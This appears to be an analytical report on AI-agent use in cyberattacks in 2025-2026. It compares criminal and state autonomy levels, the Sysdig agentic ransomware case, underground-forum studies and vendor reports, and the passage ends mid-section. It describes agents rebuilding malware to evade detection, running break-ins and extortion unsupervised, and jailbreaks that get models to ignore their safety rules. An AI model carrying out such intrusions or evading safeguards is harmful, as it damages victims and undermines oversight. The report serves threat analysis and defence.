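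Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Several techniques that intruders use inside a network became more common, while phishing and malware development became less common. The report interprets this as attackers using AI at later stages of their attacks.

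The rise in scores does not necessarily mean that agents acted more autonomously. The score adds up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. A person who approves every command in a serious break-in could therefore score higher than one who leaves an agent to write harmless malware on its own. Techniques such as lateral movement carry some of the highest weights in the scoring, so a shift towards them would raise the scores even if people supervised the AI as closely as before. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

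The Chinese espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and some low-risk ones. It differed from them in having a framework that let agents link these techniques together without constant supervision. ATT&CK has no category for such a framework, so a list of techniques misses it. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers began using AI for more hands-on work, but it cannot show how many of them stopped approving the AI's steps.

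### Spies and thieves in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. It is more informative about autonomy because it describes who made which decisions. Its most detailed case involving a state is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, diplomatic missions and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

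Agents took over much of the operation's maintenance. When a security product detected the group's malware, the agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Other automated workflows set up phishing campaigns and monitored for successful break-ins. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no person involved. The operator stepped in mainly to improve the workflows.

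The operator supervised the break-ins more closely. The agents ran commands inside victims' networks and collected passwords, but a person made each targeting decision. According to Anthropic, Microsoft described part of the same activity in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report covered the methods of theft and malware delivery, so it supports the claim that the attacks happened more than it supports Anthropic's account of who directed them.

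The criminals in the report include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They worked separately, with their own tools, and often gave their agents only a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to. The agent then explored the victim's systems, wrote and ran programs, and kept trying until it finished. In many cases, the criminals may not have understood the victim's systems at all.

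One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. These tokens let their holder into an account without a password. Anthropic says AI agents did "nearly all of the work". Another attack went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

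Speed and scale did not always come from agents. One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that developers had left in the code, but a conventional program can do both without an agent. The agents worked out what to do with access to an unfamiliar company.

The Russian spies and the ShinyHunters affiliates both made the largest decisions themselves. They set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, and the criminals also decided how to make money from it. The main difference was that, between those steps, the spies' agents worked through a break-in under direction, while the criminals' agents could pursue a general goal through several companies' systems for hours or days.

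Another financially motivated group, the Russian-speaking GTG-50020, used both approaches. In one workflow, a person directed agents against a list of targets, and the system retested what the agents found. In another, agents worked unsupervised, testing web applications and exploiting the flaws they found. The group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

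A single French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a comparable campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist used agents to search for weaknesses, review code and extract data. The campaign breached at least 14 of its 42 targets. The case shows that one person without a state's resources could run such a campaign, but it isn't evidence of what criminals do for profit, because the hacktivist wanted to expose people connected to a political movement.

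The most independent agents in the report collected information and looked for software flaws. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, had 13 agents collecting material from websites on a schedule. Other agents looked for flaws while their owners were away, and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. People were more involved when the group broke into a network. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says what it collected matched state priorities, but doesn't name a government agency behind it.

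An agent can also be highly autonomous and achieve little. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used Telegram to direct an agent built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The agent found possible targets, obtained tools and began attacks without human intervention. However, Unit 42 attributes the campaign's confirmed impact to the attacker's manual work. We can't tell from the attacker's language who employs them, so this case doesn't help compare criminals with states.

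### Has an agent run a whole ransomware attack?

In early July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig announced the first ransomware attack that it believed an AI had directed from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the intruder entered an internet-facing server, searched it for passwords and then attacked a company's main database server. There it locked 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. Sysdig found no link to a government or an established gang, and thinks the motive was financial.

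The evidence that an agent did this work is fairly strong. The intruder ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining why each step was worthwhile. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once, but AI models often do. After one failed login, the intruder diagnosed the problem and sent a correct 15-line fix within 31 seconds. It also responded sensibly to text planted on the first server. The planted text suggests that this server was a decoy, which would explain how Sysdig could watch so closely.

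Describing the attack as "end to end" leaves out important human decisions. Clark told CyberScoop that a person chose the victim, set up the operation and provided the servers behind it (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, 2026). The agent also used a database password that it had not found during the attack, so a person had probably obtained it earlier. Once the attack began, Sysdig saw no sign of anyone approving the agent's steps. That puts the human at level 5 for the attack itself, although Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions.

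The attack was incompetent as extortion. The agent created a key to lock the records and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The ransom note's Bitcoin address appears as an example in technical documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet. Clark could not establish whether the criminal controlled the wallet or the model had reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

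ZeroFox (2026), another security company, expects such failures to be common. It considers code written by autonomous agents unreliable and thinks the agents are likely to make extortion demands that don't work. It also predicts that the next such ransomware attack will come from an unknown or low-status group, since the leading gangs have more to lose. If victims learn that paying a gang doesn't restore their files, the gang will find it harder to get later victims to pay, which matters less to a beginner with no reputation to protect.

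The Sysdig case is consistent with the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because a person chose the victim and the attack relied on weaknesses that had been known for years.

A ransomware attack on British schools in September 2026 involved more human direction. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into one school's network and used its ordinary Windows tools to reach others. Baciu inferred what the AI and the person each did from the pauses between commands. When a command failed, the attacker tried again after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Before one of these sequences, the commands came two to sixteen minutes apart, which is more like a person reading the results and deciding what to do next.

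Baciu concludes that a person probably chose the tasks while a model corrected failed commands. He calls it the first such hybrid that Bitdefender has investigated. But the company had no access to the attacker's computer, so he cannot rule out that a person was copying each command from a chatbot and pasting the result back. The case is level 2 if an agent handled the retries and level 1 if the attacker copied everything by hand. Manual copying is less likely in the Sysdig case, where the intruder made some corrections within 12 to 19 seconds and ran hundreds of pieces of code.

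### Are the most autonomous attackers criminals or states?

None of the investigators used Feng and colleagues' scale, so the levels below are approximate. For the cases with a GTG number, the evidence on autonomy comes from Anthropic alone.

| Case | Kind of actor | Decisions people kept | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, summer 2025 | Criminal | Direction of the campaign | 2–3 |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | State | Targets, each main escalation, data to take | 4 |
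| GTG-20006, 2026 | State | Each target, direction of break-ins | 2–3 for break-ins, 5 for maintenance |
| GTG-10007, 2026 | Espionage, government link unclear | Involvement in break-ins | 2–3 for break-ins, 5 for collection and research |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Criminal | Goals, review of data, extortion | 4–5 |
| GTG-50020, 2026 | Criminal | Targets, use of stolen data | 3–5 |
| GTG-50029, spring 2026 | Hacktivist | Targets, publication | 4–5 |
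| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Probably criminal | Victim, servers, instructions | 5 during the attack |
| 3AM affiliate, September 2026 | Criminal | Most of the next steps | 1–2 |

In 2025 the state group used AI agents more autonomously than the criminal group did. By 2026 criminals and a hacktivist had carried out the most autonomous break-ins in the table, while the spies gave agents the most freedom in maintenance, research and collecting public material.

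The cost of failure plausibly explains this. In the earlier model, a break-in needed a success rate of about 20% when each failure cost the gang $5,000. An opportunist with thousands of stolen passwords has less to lose. If each failure costs $100 and the agent runs on a stolen account at almost no cost, the required rate for the same $20,000 gain falls to 0.5%. A spy agency that values a successful break-in at $200,000 and would pay $300,000 to avoid discovery would need a success rate of 60%. All these values are illustrative.

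Criminals do run AI on stolen accounts. ShinyHunters affiliates took their victims' keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month. Stolen keys reduce the expense and the risk of being identified, which might otherwise discourage criminals from running agents for long periods, because somebody else is billed and the activity looks like the key owner's.

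The same reasoning explains why the Russian group left its malware maintenance to agents. If a rebuilt program still triggers a security product in the group's own tests, the group loses a little time, but if an agent makes a mistake inside a defence ministry, the group may lose its access and reveal its methods. Spies and criminals may therefore differ less in their attitude to AI than in how many of their tasks they can get wrong without serious consequences.

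The Chinese campaign of 2025 fits this explanation less well, since its agents worked fast and conspicuously against valuable targets. CyberScoop's article on the case mentions that the attackers may have wanted to send a message by showing what they could do. If so, being discovered may have mattered less to them than to most spies.

A handful of cases can't establish that criminals generally give agents more freedom than states do. It is also getting harder to tell which cases are criminal and which are state-run. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) highlights Anthropic's conclusion that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. An investigator who still assumes that skilled attackers work for governments could mistake a criminal's agent for a state's.

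As with fraud, the size of the harm is a poor guide to how autonomously the AI acted. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found, while the highly autonomous JADEPUFFER attack may have been unable to collect a ransom.

### How quickly did the methods spread?

Anthropic says that the way of working it documented in the Chinese espionage campaign, which it detected in mid-September 2025, has since spread to every class of attacker it investigates. The hacktivist was active six to nine months after that detection, in spring 2026, and the Sysdig ransomware attack came about nine months after it. Anthropic dates the ShinyHunters activity only to between December 2025 and August 2026, roughly three to eleven months after the detection.

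These delays are measured between known cases and may be too long or too short. Both the Chinese group and the criminals must have started before Anthropic noticed them, and an unknown gang may have used the same methods first. Criminals did not learn from spies that an agent could work inside a victim's network, because the GTG-2002 extortion campaign came before Anthropic detected the Chinese one. The state group's innovation was to let its agents work longer between approvals.

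The order of events also doesn't show that criminals copied the state group, since two groups can arrive at the same method a few months apart when both have just gained access to the same tools. The state group's framework relied mostly on open-source tools for security testing, and Anthropic warned at the time that this could help such methods spread quickly. By 2026 anyone could download ready-made frameworks that did much of the same work, and both GTG-50020 and the hacktivist used them. Every kind of attacker was also getting access to better models at the same time.

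If criminals were learning from spies, new methods would appear in espionage first, giving defenders some time to prepare for criminal use. If both were responding to the same public tools, either group could use a new method first, or both could start at about the same time. The evidence favours shared tools, since the investigators name specific public frameworks but no case in which a state group passed its own software to criminals.

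In either case, much of any interval passes before a report is published. Anthropic reported the Chinese campaign about two months after detecting it, but its September 2026 report included activity up to nine months old. Bitdefender took seven weeks to publish its account of the school attack, while Sysdig took only days.

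## What do underground forums and markets show?

Investigators learned about the AI-run break-ins of 2025 and 2026 from victims' logs and AI companies' records, which mostly capture unusual attackers. Underground forums, the websites and chat channels where people trade and discuss criminal tools, show more of what ordinary offenders think of AI. The posts are also dated, so a forecaster could compare their timing with that of legitimate adoption.

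### Three years of forum threads

In the largest study, Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts for words connected with AI. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Their search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads probably have little to do with AI.

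Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. It never assigned more than 100 threads from a single month to those 11 topics. The true number of AI threads was probably higher, because the software assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

Two researchers then coded about 3,200 threads by hand. They sampled 600 of these at random, 300 of them topic by topic, and used a language model to select the rest. The model's selection was overwhelmingly about programming with AI. They write that this selection alone would have been "wholly misleading", because other uses were far more common in the random samples.

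Most of those uses belonged to old money-making schemes. People who run spam websites used chatbots to fill hundreds of pages with text, hoping to rank high in Google's results and earn advertising money. Others used AI to run social media bots or to chat with the victims of romance scams. These schemes relied on automation long before ChatGPT because each page or conversation earns so little. They still took a lot of human work. Spammers rewrote the text so that Google wouldn't penalise it. One forum member had seen others let a model answer messages by itself, but said a complicated question gave it away.

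Some of the same criminals were meanwhile reacting to ordinary users' adoption of legitimate AI, which was hurting their business. Spammers complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and responded by producing even more pages. Some romance scammers believed that lonely people were turning to companion chatbots instead. Forum members advised one seller of sexual chats to advertise that a real woman was answering and charge more for it.

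### Coding assistants and agents

Forum members who could already program found that coding assistants saved them time, though many of their success stories came from day jobs and hobbies. Beginners gained little because they couldn't spot a model's mistakes and ready-made criminal scripts were easier to use. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

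Forum members often asked for free access to products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertise as chatbots without safety limits, but hardly any reported success with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Most members preferred mainstream models and shared "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. After late 2024, jailbreaks became hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

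Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents for the logistics of cybercrime, and no market for AI services that would set up servers, manage botnets or turn stolen money into cash. They acknowledge that established criminals may use agents quietly, but argue that if agents were useful, someone would already have been selling them or sharing guides.

One of their own observations weakens that argument. When members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others usually told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already offered. A criminal who can subscribe to a good mainstream agent doesn't need to buy one from a forum seller. The lack of guides is therefore better evidence than the lack of a market, because people would still want advice on using a mainstream agent for crime.

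The forums also offer a little evidence on delegation. In spring 2025 one member wrote that they wouldn't trust AI "beyond my own supervision", and expected an unsupervised assistant to use up their credits within a day. The member was writing about software, where one error can ruin the product, so this caution doesn't contradict the earlier model, in which a scammer can ignore most failures.

### A crime gang in a box, or vibercrime?

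Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two scenarios. In the more dramatic one, called the "Stand-Alone Complex" after a science-fiction series, agents take over much of the work that criminals now buy from one another. One person could then run a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and collect the income. People would still have to maintain the system and respond to the police and rival gangs, but the organisation of cybercrime would change completely.

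The modest scenario is "vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. In this scenario, skilled criminals become somewhat more productive, and beginners get started more easily and fill the market with shoddy products. The business of cybercrime otherwise stays much the same.

The data favour the vibercrime scenario but support only half of it. Skilled members did save time, but the expected wave of newly capable beginners did not appear. Hughes and colleagues therefore conclude that even vibercrime may overstate the disruption so far. They do see "glimmers" of the dramatic scenario among spammers and bot operators, who already use large automated systems against those of the big platforms.

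The University of Edinburgh announced the study under the headline *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which overstates the paper's findings, since AI clearly did make inroads into spam and social media bots. The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups, organised crime and people who communicate privately. It also includes a warning that a major innovation could still spread in 2026.

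### Behind the vetting process

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (2026) fills part of this gap. Dupont, who proposed tracking the share of AI-powered products, wrote it with Whelan and Paquette. It covers 21 forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The data came from Flare, a threat intelligence company that employs one of the authors.

Flare's AI search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and the researchers kept 163, with messages from 1,661 contributors. They excluded discussions of AI-generated pornography, so the sample leaves out one of the trades that Hughes and colleagues had found. It may also over-represent some kinds of discussion because an AI tool made the first selection.

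Although nearly a third of the threads showed a high level of technical expertise, the results resemble those from the open forums. The most common theme was the misuse of legal AI products, and ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about them. Members mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but only six more than twice. Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity".

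Agents were more visible here. Some participants discussed having them negotiate unsupervised with ransomware victims, and one seller offered an AI that would phone victims and talk to them like a person. These were plans and offers, so they don't show that anyone had left a negotiation to an agent.

Some forum members thought criminals were behind in using AI. In January 2025 one wrote that attackers had always been a step ahead of defenders but were now a little behind, because a security company was already using AI to analyse threats. When members of a leading Russian-language forum asked for a section on AI that March, one of them wrote, "We are lagging behind, comrades." Two remarks can't settle who adopted AI first, but they show that not all criminals believe the saying that criminals are early adopters.

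Dupont and colleagues warn that an unknown number of posts may come from undercover security analysts, who have to keep posting to maintain their cover. Real criminals may keep their most valuable methods to themselves.

### What buyers got for their money

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to buy the products as well as reading posts about them. For this older study, *Malla*, they collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 listings advertised malicious AI services, and these came from 11 sellers offering 14 services.

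The researchers bought seven of the 14 and got two more as free samples. One seller became suspicious and refused to deal with them. Three others, including WormGPT's, promised access on payment but never delivered it. Several forum users had the same complaint about WormGPT, but its two known cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in under two months.

Lin and colleagues then tested the nine services. They asked for programs that would exploit two known flaws in a piece of software, and received 50. Only 22 compiled into runnable code, and none of those worked against the software. Some of the services' programs did succeed against a training site built to be vulnerable. In a separate survey, people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails written without AI.

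By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked, but 24 of the 25 original advertisements were still up. The models behind these services are long out of date, so the test results are no guide to what criminals could buy in 2026. The gap between advertisements and working products is more likely to still exist.

### What security companies reported in 2026

The companies' reports from 2026 sound more alarming, but some reach the same conclusion about autonomy as the academics. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes AI as a "productivity layer" that helps criminals write lures, fix code and sort stolen data. It says that fully autonomous hacking systems may be possible, but that attackers are not embracing them as expected. Rapid7 calls the market volatile and full of hype. For example, recent products named WormGPT share no code with the original and are often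 just interfaces to commercial models. The report does not count products or users, so its statement about autonomy is a judgement by analysts who follow the market.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* collects sample posts, mostly from March and April 2026, whose claims the company did not validate. Sophos found both experimentation and scepticism, including worries that AI would take work from professional malware writers. Only a limited number of criminals were using generative AI for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or access. Sophos did see more offers to hire AI specialists after the start of 2026, as well as sellers using the word "agentic" to make their products stand out. One seller had connected an established hacking tool to Claude, which added convenience more than any new method of attack.

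Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) goes further and says that AI tools have moved from experiment to commerce. Its evidence is a handful of offers from the first half of 2026, including chatbots without safety limits, a service for disguising malware, and a buyer who paid between 50 cents and $35 each for stolen Claude login sessions. One advertised tool, APEX AI, takes a target's name and returns a full attack plan with the commands for each step. Trellix calls this autonomous, but by that description the tool plans the attack and the buyer carries it out. An advertisement for what may be the same product says that it works "for you, not instead of you".

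Trellix says the services it documents are in active use, but it could not verify whether APEX AI consistently does what its seller claims, or what kind of model two of the chatbots use.

Flashpoint (2026), a threat intelligence company, counted 362,000 mentions of AI in illicit discussions in November 2025 and more than 6 million in December, a rise of about 1,500%. The company interprets this as a rapid move from experimentation to working malicious systems. Its vice-president Ian Gray was more cautious in Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*. He called the surge a meaningful signal, but said that widespread operational use had not yet arrived and that criminals still struggled to join separate tools into one reliable process.

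The same article gives a figure of 1.5 billion illicit discussions of AI, apparently for all of 2025. That figure must have been counted differently, because twelve months at December's peak would total only about 72 million. The midyear edition of Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts more than 22 million posts from January to June, or about 3.7 million a month. If the company counted posts the same way throughout, that monthly average is almost 40% below the December peak.

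Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Halcyon, a company that specialises in ransomware, found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered tools in December and 1,486 in February. Halcyon's count was lowest in December, the month when Flashpoint's peaked. Halcyon examined about 4,000 entries from selected channels, forums and markets, while Flashpoint counts mentions across a vast collection. A percentage rise from either company depends heavily on where it looked and which words it counted.

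### Talk, advertisements, sales and use

These sources disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things.

| Source | Period of the data | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Nov 2022–Dec 2025 | Talk on open forums, including accounts of use | Little disruption, almost no talk of agents |
| Dupont and colleagues | Jan–July 2025 | Talk on open and vetted forums | Curiosity and experiments |
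| Lin and colleagues | Nov 2022–Mar 2024 | Advertisements, payments and tests | 14 services advertised, 9 obtained |
| Rapid7 | Up to June 2026 | Analysts' judgement of the market | AI saves labour, full autonomy lags |
| Sophos | Mostly spring 2026 | Selected posts and advertisements | Interest mixed with scepticism |
| Trellix | First half of 2026 | Selected advertisements | A more commercial market |
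| Flashpoint | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mentions of AI | 362,000, then over 6 million |
| Muncaster, on Halcyon | Dec–Feb | Posts mentioning AI tools | 38, then 1,486 |

Forum discussion mainly measures interest, and it can decline either because a method works or because it disappoints. In the Cambridge data, threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues think this happened because people needed less advice once their methods worked. Threads about chatbots like WormGPT also declined, after many users had found them disappointing. News can also increase discussion without anyone having to use the tool. Sophos reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's announcement of a powerful unreleased model started a debate among established forum members.

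An advertisement shows what a seller hopes to sell, and it may remain after the product is gone, as most did in Lin and colleagues' study. Adding up advertisements from several reports can also count the same product twice. For example, Sophos and Trellix both describe a tool from the seller ApexDev.

Sales are better evidence of demand because buyers risk their own money. But the payments to WormGPT show that a product can earn money without reaching everyone who pays for it. Sales also leave out criminals who use an ordinary subscription or a free tool, as GTG-50020 did.

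Criminals' use of AI in actual operations matters most for forecasting autonomy, but it is hard to observe on forums. A successful gang has little reason to publish its methods. Even when a member describes using an agent, readers can rarely check how often a person stepped in.

### Can the academics and the companies both be right?

A market can fill up with advertisements while most buyers use AI only to write messages and fix code. A Russian trade-press article, Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), reports that sellers on the dark web pass off ordinary language models as "hacker AI", while agents already take part in real attacks. Both findings come from one study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University.

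The academic studies are also older. The Cambridge data end ten days into the month in which Flashpoint recorded its surge, and Dupont and colleagues' data end in July 2025, before Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign. By October 2026 there were signs of the market that Hughes and colleagues had looked for but not found. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums, along with a 67% increase in discussion of AI agents. The tool runs on stolen keys for AI services. By Hughes and colleagues' reasoning, such a market suggests that some criminals now find agents useful.

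The forum studies are harder to reconcile with the most autonomous break-ins of 2026, unless the studies and the break-ins involve different people. The ShinyHunters affiliates worked separately and used their own tools, so their methods might never have appeared on a forum. Forum posts are better evidence of when typical criminals adopt a method than of when the first criminals try it.

Underground forums and markets may become less useful as evidence of how criminals use AI. Flashpoint's midyear report says that criminals increasingly run AI tools on their own machines and have less need to ask for help or buy services in public. Flashpoint sells access to hard-to-reach criminal channels, so it benefits if customers believe this. But if the report is right, criminals could talk less about AI in public while delegating more to agents.

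## Who used agents first, and who gave them more freedom?

To test who used agents first, we can compare the earliest lawful example of each use with the earliest documented crime. This is more direct than relying on underground forums, where criminals sometimes complain that they are behind in using AI, because forum posts can't show who came first.

### Five uses compared

The table below does this for five uses. The dates for legitimate use refer to real work outside a laboratory. Several are the dates of public announcements, so the first use may have been earlier.

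| Use | First legitimate use | First documented criminal use | Gap in months | What could change the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | March 2024 | About July 2025 | 16 | About 5 from the release of Claude Code |
| AI search for unknown software flaws | October 2024 | By May 2026 | Up to 19 | Shorter, since nobody has published the date of the criminals' discovery |
| Automated security testing | By June 2025 | Early 2026 | 7–9 | About 1 if a criminal's break-ins with a coding agent count |
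| Voice agents in call centres | By May 2024 | During 2025 | 8–19 | Shorter if earlier victims mistook bots for people |
| Programs that call a model while running | June 2020 | June 2025 | 60 | 27 if only programs that run the model's code count |

Devin, the programming agent that Feng and colleagues placed at level 4, had its first customers in March 2024. The earliest documented crime with a coding agent is the GTG-2002 extortion campaign. Anthropic reported it in August 2025 and counted victims from the previous month, so most of the activity probably took place around July. The criminal used Claude Code, which came out in February 2025, so the gap between release and criminal use was only about five months for that particular product.

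Attackers adopted OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, about as quickly. It appeared in November 2025. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker using it alongside Claude Code by April 2026, in an operation with more than 900 successful exploits. The attacker was collecting passwords and keys, which looks like ordinary crime, although spies can use stolen keys too.

The gap between researchers and criminals is longer in the search for unknown software flaws. In October 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The comparable criminal case is a zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026. Google is confident that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. A chatbot may have been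 enough for this, so criminals may have started using agents even later.

In June 2025, an agent from XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes a cybercrime group, discovered in early 2026, that used AI security-testing tools in real break-ins. One of these tools, PentestGPT, had been public for more than two years by then, since academic researchers released it in 2023. However, GTG-2002 had already used a general coding agent to break into networks. Counting that as automated testing would reduce the gap between XBOW's ranking and criminal use to about a month.

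The date for criminal use of voice agents is imprecise. Europol's account of voice bots that screen fraud victims rests mainly on investigations from 2025 and gives no month. Hotel and casino companies were using voice assistants from the London company PolyAI to answer customers' calls by May 2024. Google's Duplex, which phoned restaurants to book tables, was available in 2018, and counting it would add more than five years to the gap between legitimate and criminal use.

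The five-year gap for programs that call a model somewhat overstates how far criminals lagged behind developers. Developers could build on OpenAI's GPT-3 from June 2020, but a game that uses a model to write the next line of a story does much less than PROMPTFLUX, which uses one to generate new code. A closer comparison is Auto-GPT, a freely available agent that could write and run programs. It came out in March 2023, which leaves a gap of 27 months, though PROMPTFLUX was unfinished and may not have been criminal.

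Late discovery hides early use by criminals more than early use by legitimate users. If, for example, criminals had started 9 months before each documented date, they would still have been 7 months behind legitimate users with coding agents, up to 10 months behind in searching for flaws, and 51 months behind with programs that call a model. In security testing they would have been level or up to 2 months ahead, and with voice agents anywhere from 1 month ahead to 10 months behind. It is therefore fairly safe to say that legitimate users came first in three of the five uses.

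### How far had businesses got by 2026?

A few early customers are weak evidence about the average firm. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2023, and 9% to 10% did by mid-2025. Late in 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about one in six, largely because of the new wording. The question covers all kinds of AI, so the share using agents was probably much smaller.

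The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agent products, rates how much autonomy the products allow. It places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale and web-browsing agents at levels 4 to 5. Business agents can also reach level 5 once a company has set them up. An ordinary firm could therefore buy a highly autonomous agent by the end of 2025, but many customers presumably gave their agents less autonomy than the product allowed.

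Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026 are closer to actual behaviour. Anthropic estimated that 80% of actions through its public API came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, like sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who delegate more.

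Anthropic's own staff also intervened less in Claude Code's work, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

People remain involved in most programming even at a leading AI lab. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. Someone who steers may give one instruction and then leave the agent alone for an hour, so people could still be delegating a lot of the work.

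A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems. His remark can be consistent with the October figure, because a lab can use AI for nearly everything and still have people direct most of the work.

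Typical criminals do not seem to be ahead of typical businesses in using agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, to research a subject or fix a problem. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day when most American firms reported no AI use. They were ahead of those firms in using chatbots, but they copied ChatGPT's answers by hand and had not yet started using agents.

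### Do criminals get the best models?

Criminals could start using agents early and still trail legitimate users because their models are weaker. In the operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos models was one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers to copy its abilities.

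Safeguards probably explain part of this. Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce what attackers can get Mythos to do, and it offers the model only to selected organisations. GTG-50020 tried and failed to access an unreleased Claude model, which shows that at least one gang wanted a better model than it could get.

Timing probably explains another part. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic's strongest model was still unreleased in April, when criminals were debating it on forums. They had at most a few months to misuse Fable before that period ended. Most law-abiding companies did not have Mythos either, so criminals could be well behind the frontier and still have the same models as an ordinary customer.

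Many crimes don't require the best model. The Android malware PROMPTSPY, for example, calls Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. A gang that sends romantic messages or sorts stolen passwords may gain little from a model that can prove theorems. If so, the absence of Fable reflects criminals' needs as well as their access.

According to Google, some attackers use middlemen and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to premium models and avoid usage limits. But unofficial suppliers are unreliable. Anthropic investigated a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

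The September report covers selected cases at one company, so it can't rule out misuse of Fable that Anthropic missed, or misuse of another company's best model. It supports the modest conclusion that criminals lagged behind the most capable Claude models during those months, partly because access to them was restricted. A forecaster who relied on these cases alone would have underestimated what the best agents could do in the summer of 2026.

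### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, the discovery of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, tested how fast attackers can move. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, explains that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed in the software because the researchers thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working exploits, which became known as PHP2Shell, and warned the language's maintainer, the PHP Foundation.

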